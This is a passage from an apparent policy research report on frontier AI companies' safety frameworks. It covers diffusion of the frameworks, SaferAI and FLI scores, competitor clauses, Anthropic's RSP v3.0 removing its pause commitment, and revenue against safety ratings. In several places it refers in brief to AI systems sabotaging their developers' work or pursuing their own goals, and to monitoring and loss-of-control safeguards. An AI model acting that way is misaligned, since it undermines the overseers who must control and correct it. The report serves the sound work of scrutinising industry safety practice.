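Internal records, such as early drafts, comments and minutes, would be the most direct evidence. They would show whether staff were working from a rival's framework, METR's examples or the Seoul text, and whether managers approved the project because a competitor had acted or because a summit was coming. Litigation or a legislative inquiry could make such records public. Interviews with the people who wrote the frameworks would be easier to arrange, but companies have reasons to present themselves as leaders, and memories of who influenced whom are unreliable.

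Researchers could also look for peculiarities that safety frameworks share, such as an arbitrary number or an unusual definition. Scholars trace copying between manuscripts in a similar way, through shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd error independently. By March 2025, Anthropic was comparing a model's help with what people could find online in 2023, while OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. If both companies had chosen the same year without an obvious reason, copying would be much more likely. They share the idea of a fixed baseline, but either could have reached that alone.

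Adoption by companies that had made no promise would also help, and the one partial example is Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. It published its policy by August 2024, at least five months before it signed the Seoul commitments. The policy covers "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", METR's name for a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Magic shows that a company could take up the idea without a deadline, but its use of METR's term suggests that it learned at least partly from METR.

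New frameworks from large American and European developers will be weaker evidence of whether companies copy one another, because some laws now require them. Practices that no government has requested, such as Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers, could be better evidence. Anthropic says that rivals have added similar classifiers. If those companies had no common adviser and no summit to prepare for, and they reproduced arbitrary details of Anthropic's design, copying would be the most likely explanation.

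## Whether the content survives copying, and whether conduct follows

In December 2025, METR found 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%, in the twelve published safety frameworks. That same month, researchers at SaferAI, an organization that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave the median framework from the same twelve companies a score of 18% (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, since revised). METR recorded whether a framework covered a topic, while SaferAI's researchers judged how much the company had promised about it. If companies copy for legitimacy, topics should spread more easily than demanding promises.

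### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took their standard from industries with long experience of managing severe risks, such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They turned it into 65 criteria in four areas:

- Risk identification: how the company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and what measurements would show that it is near the limit.
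- Risk treatment: which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they still work.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can challenge the decision, and who audits the result.

Each area counts for a quarter of the total. Within an area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Twelve companies and 65 criteria make 780 scores, each on a scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). A company that says it "will" do something scores higher than one that says it "may consider" it. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so a company that disagrees can see which passage they relied on.

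Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. No company got more than 50% in any area. The researchers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026.

Safety topics spread more widely across the frameworks than binding promises did, a difference that METR's counts leave out. METR found that all twelve frameworks covered accountability, but eight companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. METR also credited nine companies with conditions for halting a release, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" in their passages on pausing.

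It is less clear that copying diluted the content. The three companies that published frameworks before the Seoul summit average 29%, and the nine that followed average 16%, but the early companies have had longer to revise theirs. Magic (11%) and Naver (10%), which followed soonest, also score lower than most of the companies that published around the Paris deadline, so frameworks did not simply get weaker as the idea spread.

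The low scores also depend on the standard used. Stelling and colleagues call theirs aspirational, and they compare documents a few years old with practices that other industries developed over decades. Differences in scores between companies and areas are therefore more informative than the overall level.

### The peer ceiling

To find out how much companies could gain by copying one another, the researchers took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion and combined these using the same weights. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the peer ceiling.

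The peer ceiling measures incomplete diffusion. If every company had copied the best available promises, all twelve would score 54%. The median company is 36 points below that, and even Anthropic is 20 points below. Companies could not gain the other 46 points, between the ceiling and a perfect score, by copying one another's current frameworks.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Points available by copying | Points beyond the ceiling |
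|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 | 25 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 | 46 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 | 53 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 | 61 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 | 46 |

Good governance practices exist but are scattered across companies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves training and release decisions. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, and OpenAI has an advisory group that reviews test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI and Naver give a board committee power over decisions. Banks and nuclear operators have long had similar arrangements, so a company that lacks them has plenty of examples to follow. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem is getting companies to adopt these practices.

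They suggest that risk analysis may instead have an innovation problem, because mature methods may not exist yet. Every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. Safeguards against losing control of an AI system, which are part of risk treatment, are in a similar state, with a median score of 6%. For these, companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

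However, even the highest score can be low on a practice that is easy to invent. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Making that promise requires no new science, only a willingness to accept bad publicity, and the institutional view predicts that companies will avoid assessment they can't control. Practices can also disappear after they are invented. OpenAI's first framework set up a workstream to look for new kinds of risk, but no current framework scores above 10% on finding unknown risks.

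The 54% ceiling is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores tends to select one where the researchers were generous. Also, a rule that suits one company may not work in another.

The chemical industry's experience suggested that AI frameworks would do most to protect the companies' own property. The scores fit this, with a ceiling of 74% for security measures such as preventing the theft of model weights, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse of released models. Stelling and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that companies can borrow established methods from cybersecurity.

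### Good promises from companies outside the leading five

On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI has the best score. At least eight of these criteria concern governance. For example, G42 promises annual external audits, Microsoft names senior executives responsible for risk, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. Google DeepMind scored only 12% on governance, below most of these smaller or less advanced developers.

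The other seven companies may supply useful variation that the leaders could copy, or they may be able to make ambitious promises because their models are less capable and nobody presses them to follow through. The second reading is persuasive for promises to halt development, which require nothing of a company while its models are far below the threshold. It is less persuasive for audits and safety drills, which take staff time whatever the models can do, though an audit is still less threatening to a company that has no frontier model to delay.

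SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses, so G42's third place may partly reflect advice from the organization that scored it. Nobody has yet checked whether the companies that make the best promises also have the best record of keeping them. But a company's motive for making a promise matters little to whether others can copy it. Google DeepMind could adopt G42's promise of an annual audit even if G42 made it only for show.

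### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for public evidence that sixteen companies met the White House commitments introduced in 2023. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and covers evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024.

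Companies kept their promises best where doing so also helped them sell. All sixteen reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented test attacks on their own models that covered every danger named in the commitments, and only they had agreements giving government testers direct access to their models. In the study, these are the clearest cases of companies carrying out the tests they had promised.

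Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero and an average of 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but their company scores don't yield that average.) The low score looks inconsistent with SaferAI's finding that security promises are among the most precise. But it could reflect secrecy as well as neglect, since a company may have good reason not to describe its defences in public.

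Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. If shared bodies raise standards, they would produce such a gap, but the members also include the largest and most advanced developers, and most of them signed the commitments first. The study has no earlier scores to show whether members improved after joining.

Several features of the scoring could make companies look better or worse than they are:

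- A company that did the work but published nothing scored zero.
- A company could score for a partial step. Meta got credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.
- Some companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce them.
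- The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their judgements. By chance alone, they would have agreed on about half.

An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues summarize, found a similar pattern. Six of the first seven signatories answered its questions, and they had made more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information or reporting publicly. Neither check can show how much of this the companies would have done without the commitments.

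### Grades for documents and grades for tests

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' frameworks separately from the tests those companies have carried out. The table shows its summer 2026 grades beside the SaferAI and White House scores.

| Company | SaferAI framework score | White House score | Institute's grade for framework | Institute's grade for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | B− | C+ |
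| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C+ | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | – | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% (Google) | C | C+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | – | D | D− |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | F |
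| DeepSeek | – | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F | F |

Five of the nine companies got a lower grade for testing than for their framework, but the difference was never more than one step. The eight companies with both a SaferAI score and a White House score rank in nearly the same order on both (rank correlation of about 0.86), so companies that promise more in their frameworks also tend to have more documented safety work. This counts against the strongest form of decoupling, in which a company's framework would be unrelated to its conduct.

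The evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests, because large companies with big policy teams can publish more of everything. The Institute's panel may also have graded a company's tests more generously if it liked that company's framework. But the panel did identify specific failures, including that xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision, so the thresholds had no practical force.

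The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for AI companies have risen since the first edition in 2024. That year, Anthropic got a C and five other companies got a D+ or lower, according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By summer 2026, Anthropic had a C+, OpenAI had a C, and Meta had risen from an F to a D+, although more companies' grades had fallen than risen over the last half-year. Planning for existential safety, meaning how a company would keep control of AI far more capable than people, has remained weak. Fortune (2025) reported that companies received only Ds and Fs for it in the winter 2025 edition, and the same was true the following summer.

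Some of the Institute's criteria reflect a view of what companies should believe. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they are the bottom four in the index. Mistral objected that the criteria don't suit companies like itself, whose models anyone can download and modify. A developer can't monitor every use of a model it has given away, but it can test the model and publish the results, and Mistral also failed on testing.

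### The fall in transparency scores

Outsiders can check conduct only if companies publish enough about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Much of the fall in the average score could come from changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025. The new indicators applied to every company, so the differences between companies' losses are better evidence of reduced disclosure than the fall in the average. Mistral lost 37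 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic lost 5 and Amazon 2.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, public comparison can lead a low-ranked company to catch up with its peers, but it gives companies little reason to go further.

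A company can score high on transparency without doing well on its safety promises. IBM had the highest transparency score, 95, but Wang and colleagues gave it only 53% for the White House commitments, which was the average for all sixteen companies.

### Missing reports and completed tests

In July 2025, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports a model's abilities and test results. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's framework had committed it to sharing such results. The framework was still a draft, but xAI had also promised in Seoul to report publicly on how it was managing severe risks. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in the draft, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version a month later. Missing reports are normal in China, where developers published safety tests for 3.6% of their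 model releases, according to The Indian Express.

A test is not always evidence that voluntary promises work. OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public launch in July 2026, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that it did so at the US government's request.

A company can also run every test it promised without letting the results affect a release. Similarly, the AI ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed often set up procedures that had little effect on products. Anthropic switched on bioweapons classifiers in May 2025, which is stronger evidence that a framework can affect conduct, because the company's policy called for such protections and they changed the product.

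## Whether commitments hold when rivals do not match them

Anthropic could run its bioweapons classifiers at a cost it called reasonable, whatever its rivals did. A commitment is harder to keep when it would let a less careful rival take the lead. Several companies prepared for this by giving their safety frameworks a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards or go ahead because of what rivals have done.

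### What the clauses allow

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer recommended "escape clauses" in early voluntary commitments, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. Anthropic already had one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a post for the research organization GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also do so if another developer had passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

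In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

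OpenAI may have taken the idea for its competitor clause from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in footnotes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's revised policy, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI's staff therefore knew Anthropic's policy, which had included a broad competitor clause since October 2024. This does not prove that they borrowed the clause, but companies can copy exceptions to safety practices as well as the practices themselves.

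Google DeepMind's 2025 framework takes into account marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome. A rival's release could change the answer even if nobody at Meta decided to relax a safeguard, because a second model with the same dangerous ability would not be unique. OpenAI uses a fixed 2021 baseline, so a rival's release can change the safeguards OpenAI requires but not how dangerous it judges a model to be.

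### How one retreat can spread

Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could collectively weaken their standards. Suppose three companies, A, B and C, each have safeguards that score 70 out of 100. Each promises to stay at 70 unless its least careful rival scores lower, in which case it will match that rival. C drops to 40 to rush out a product, and A and B follow. When C later considers going back to 70, both its rivals are at 40, so it stays there too, and the drop becomes permanent for all three.

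OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's could prevent this. If each company instead stays five points above its least careful rival, A and B drop only to 45. C then moves to 50, A and B follow, and all three climb back to 70 in small steps. But if C ignores the rule and stays at 40, A and B remain at 45. The condition therefore works best if the least careful company adopts it, but that company is the least likely to do so. Real clauses permit companies to relax their safeguards but don't require them to, so the decline need not be this automatic.

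The Frontier Model Forum defends comparing a model's risk with that of rivals' models by arguing that fixed thresholds penalize the careful company and leave total risk unchanged. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, a company that holds its own model back loses sales and protects nobody. This is a good argument about misuse if the rival's model is as capable and as easy to obtain.

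The argument that a company can drop safeguards because a rival has none is much weaker for accidents caused by the company's own AI systems. If one developer's unsafeguarded systems have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a second developer with the same independent risk raises the total chance to almost 10%.

### Revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind

Companies can also weaken a promise without invoking a competitor clause. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft framework of February 2025 with the version it adopted in August:

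- In February, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards by attacking them. In August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications.
- A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that xAI "may notify" it.
- Elsewhere too, "would" became "may".

Stelling and colleagues also tracked Google DeepMind's framework, which went from version 2.0 to version 3.0 in 2025. They concluded that some revisions at the companies they tracked made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification, though Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation.

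When a company changes a commitment without giving a reason, outsiders can't tell whether it was responding to competition, correcting a mistake or protecting itself from criticism. A company might also improve its internal practice while making its public wording vaguer. xAI removed the cyber thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded, and the timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that a rival's conduct caused the removal.

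### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic gave a much fuller explanation when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the original version, it had committed to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever it could not meet the safety standard for their capability level. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, the competitor clause was in a footnote.

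Anthropic had already loosened some requirements, giving a reason each time. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the security standard had to stop.

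By early 2026, a more demanding requirement was close to taking effect. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold.

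### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that use or theft of the model won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe |
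| A model helps better-resourced groups make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend such protections to more uses, and advise governments on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, which probably requires much stronger security |
| AI systems with wide access could sabotage a company's work and make a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, how staff monitor them, and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do so |
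| AI systems greatly accelerate research | Pursue security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test models' behaviour, and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the AI systems themselves |

Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it can't follow the right-hand column. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

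Williams and Freund describe a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards for future models and could lower them only with evidence that a rival was doing less. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if there is evidence that rivals are doing more, or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix describes three situations in which rivals' conduct matters. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

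- If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay if necessary.
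- If one competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most corner-cutting in that situation, which is also where delaying alone would hurt Anthropic most. The third promise works in the opposite direction from a competitor clause by committing Anthropic to copy a rival's improvements. But it covers only safeguards that are not too burdensome, and Anthropic decides which ones qualify.

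Anthropic replaced the pause with obligations to publish. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals for security, safeguards and other work. The company will grade its progress in public and try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it. Every three to six months, it must also publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from all its public models and from internal models that pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it did to encourage regulation. If that justification plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

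Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a very highly capable model and the public version omits information that an expert would need to judge the risk. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company. They may publish criticism but not confidential information. This partly provides the freedom to publish that Stelling and colleagues found in none of the twelve frameworks. Anthropic said it was already running pilot reviews.

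The company amended the policy three times by the end of May. Version 3.1, in April, specified that the research threshold means doubling the overall rate of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity. Doubling the overall rate is probably harder. Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports. The amendments strengthened oversight in places, but none restored the commitment to pause.

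### The dispute over broken promises

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. He says a voluntary pause was never a central aim of such policies, and he regrets that the original gave such a strong impression of promising one. He believes Anthropic could not have met the highest security standards in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. He also thinks the old policy gave the company a reason to conclude that its models were below a threshold, because admitting otherwise would have had such serious consequences. He argues that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the ASL-3 protections against misuse turned out to be.

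He also thinks a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He believes some of them would treat the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In Askell and colleagues' terms, these rivals gain more by cutting corners while others are cautious than they would if everyone were cautious, so Anthropic's example could not persuade them. He concedes that a policy flexible enough to let a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. His family ties to Anthropic matter more here than in his earlier argument for rough commitments, because he is defending his own work for the company.

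Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the change more favourably. They set out three options for a company that can't meet its own standard: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the competitor clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because invoking the clause would tempt Anthropic to claim its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. But they expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. A company that announces a dangerous level of risk and carries on will also attract less attention than one that stops.

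They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that admitting the change early was better than breaking the policy later, but objects that people had relied on the promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, said that its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic benefited from people believing this, and that outsiders should now treat its "commitments" as statements of intent.

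The original policy allowed for revision and included an exception for emergencies, so Anthropic did not secretly break its terms. However, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepted that the company and its staff had made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement. Even Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. The remaining dispute is over how severe the consequences of breaking a promise should be. This affects more than Anthropic's reputation, because companies that would be careful if they trusted one another need promises that rivals can believe.

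### Competitive pressure or learning

Anthropic's rewrite fits the prediction that firms weaken or abandon commitments first where safety puts them at the greatest disadvantage. The company kept the safeguards it was already running but dropped the promise that could have stopped its AI development, and it named competition as the main reason. In the terms of the Price equation, this was within-firm change, since Anthropic acted because it expected to fall behind and not because its caution had already made it shrink.

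Other evidence suggests that Anthropic was also learning from experience. Its tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed a threshold, and a company could reasonably want better reports whatever its rivals were doing. Thomas says staff were discussing something similar to the rewrite in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change the following month, so it was not a sudden response to Claude Opus 4.6.

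Learning and competitive pressure overlap as explanations. Anthropic learned, among other things, that governments and rivals had not adopted the stronger measures it had hoped for. Even the temptation to deny that a model had crossed a threshold came largely from competition, because a pause would have disadvantaged Anthropic much less if everyone had paused. The case for learning is strongest for the Risk Reports, and the case for competitive pressure is strongest for the end of the pause commitment.

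Several kinds of evidence could separate them further:

| Evidence | If competitive pressure dominates | If learning dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Internal estimates from before the rewrite | Staff thought the old safeguards useful but too costly while rivals continued | Staff thought they would do little good even if everyone adopted them |
| Later revisions | Expensive requirements weaken as a model approaches them | Some expensive requirements become stronger, and useless cheap ones disappear |
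| Missed roadmap goals | Anthropic drops the goals that would delay products | It drops goals that tests have shown to be ineffective |
| Rivals adopt strong safeguards | Anthropic restores its own strict requirements | It keeps the new approach |

Anthropic has not yet faced a hard test of its roadmap commitments. By April 2026, it had launched its planned security research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Neither goal appears to have required it to delay a model.

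### Whether rivals followed

Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy the Risk Reports and roadmaps, but feared that they would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened theirs in 2025, before the rewrite, so they can't have been responding to it. The rewrite left OpenAI with the stricter rule on paper. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, although the framework's competitor clause could soften this requirement.

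OpenAI has since published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how its practices fit Californian and European rules. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so, unlike Anthropic, it did not use the occasion to replace its commitments.

When Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026, no other frontier developer was giving the kind of structured explanation for its decisions to proceed that the Risk Reports require. Neither their hope nor their fear has clear support so far. If rivals start publishing similar reports, it will be hard to tell why, because California and the European Union now expect companies to provide much of the same information.

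## Whether safer companies grow faster

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it expected to fall behind if it paused alone. Yet it had the best safety ratings of any frontier developer, and its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. If its safety record contributed to that growth, firm-level selection has favoured safety even as Anthropic weakened its own promises.

### Growth beside safety ratings

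Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, so it had to disclose its finances. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the Wall Street Journal as putting its 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion. By 31 October 2026, its run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales to a full year, was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

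OpenAI's revenue figures come from press reports, which conflict. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at nearly three times Anthropic's and its annualized revenue in 2026 near $50 billion. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) puts the annualized figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. The safety ratings below are the Future of Life Institute's, as reported in eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

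| Company | Revenue in 2025 | Annualized revenue, autumn 2026 | Safety rank, winter 2025 | Safety rank, summer 2026 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion | $81 billion | 1 | 1 | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Nearly $14 billion | $50–70 billion | 2 | 2 | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | 3 | 3 | C (2.01) |
| Meta | – | – | 6 | 4 | D+ |
| xAI | – | – | 4 | 7 | F (0.65) |

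Anthropic's 2025 revenue is probably the only audited figure in the table, because American rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts of a company that is going public, but not its run rate. The table gives no revenue for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI (now called SpaceXAI and part of SpaceX), because their parent companies' revenue is a poor measure of demand for their models.

Anthropic's annualized revenue is about 18 times its 2025 revenue, and OpenAI's is four or five times its own. The safer company grew faster, but with two companies there was an even chance of that if safety had no effect. Good figures for all five companies would not help much, because the correlation between their growth and safety rankings would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the rankings matched exactly or were exact opposites.

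The effect on the average safety score is also small. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI were the whole industry and kept their summer scores throughout. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue would have risen from about 25% to between 54% and 62%. The average score, weighted by revenue, would have risen by only 0.11 to 0.14 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, because a shift in revenue between two companies with such similar scores changes the average little.

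### Other reasons for Anthropic's growth

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may be enough to explain the company's growth. Software companies can tell fairly quickly whether a tool produces code that works, and they pay for it by use. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) treats possible saturation of demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products as a large uncertainty about the company's future growth.

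Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026. A more useful product would give them a reason to spend more, but a buyer who chose Anthropic for its safety record in 2025 had no obvious new safety reason to do so. Safety could have mattered more to new customers. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. But *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few purchasing decisions account for a large part of the total.

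Anthropic's growth slowed while its safety grade stayed the same. Revenue rose about 147% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then 47% from the second to the third, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several releases of Claude, and OpenAI's new model impressed them.

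Customers also did not visibly punish Anthropic for loosening its policy in February, but they may have had no better alternative. Reviewers for the safety index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A buyer who wanted such a commitment would have had to accept a less capable model, or one from a company with a worse safety record.

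Anthropic's recent wealth can't explain how it came to lead on safety, because it already had the highest grade in the 2024 index, when it was much smaller.

### What business customers pay for

Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024). Among the reasons for switching to a new model, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. The survey combined security and safety into one answer, so the 46% may include buyers worried about leaks of their own data as well as those worried about bioweapons. Buyers may also act differently from their survey answers when a better model appears.

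Customers can ask for guarantees against failures that hurt them, such as a model deleting files or exposing private records, and leave if the product fails. They can't check protection against rare catastrophes in the same way, because they can't observe a catastrophe that was prevented, such as the release of a pathogen made with a model's help. Most of the harm from such a catastrophe would also fall on other people.

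The two kinds of safety can conflict. A developer that stores conversations for longer is more likely to notice someone who spreads a dangerous project over many sessions, but a hospital or law firm may not want its records stored at all. Mowshowitz lists data retention issues with Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, among the troubles of the third quarter. If Anthropic kept the data to detect misuse, a measure that protected the public lost it sales by making its product worse on a kind of safety that customers check.

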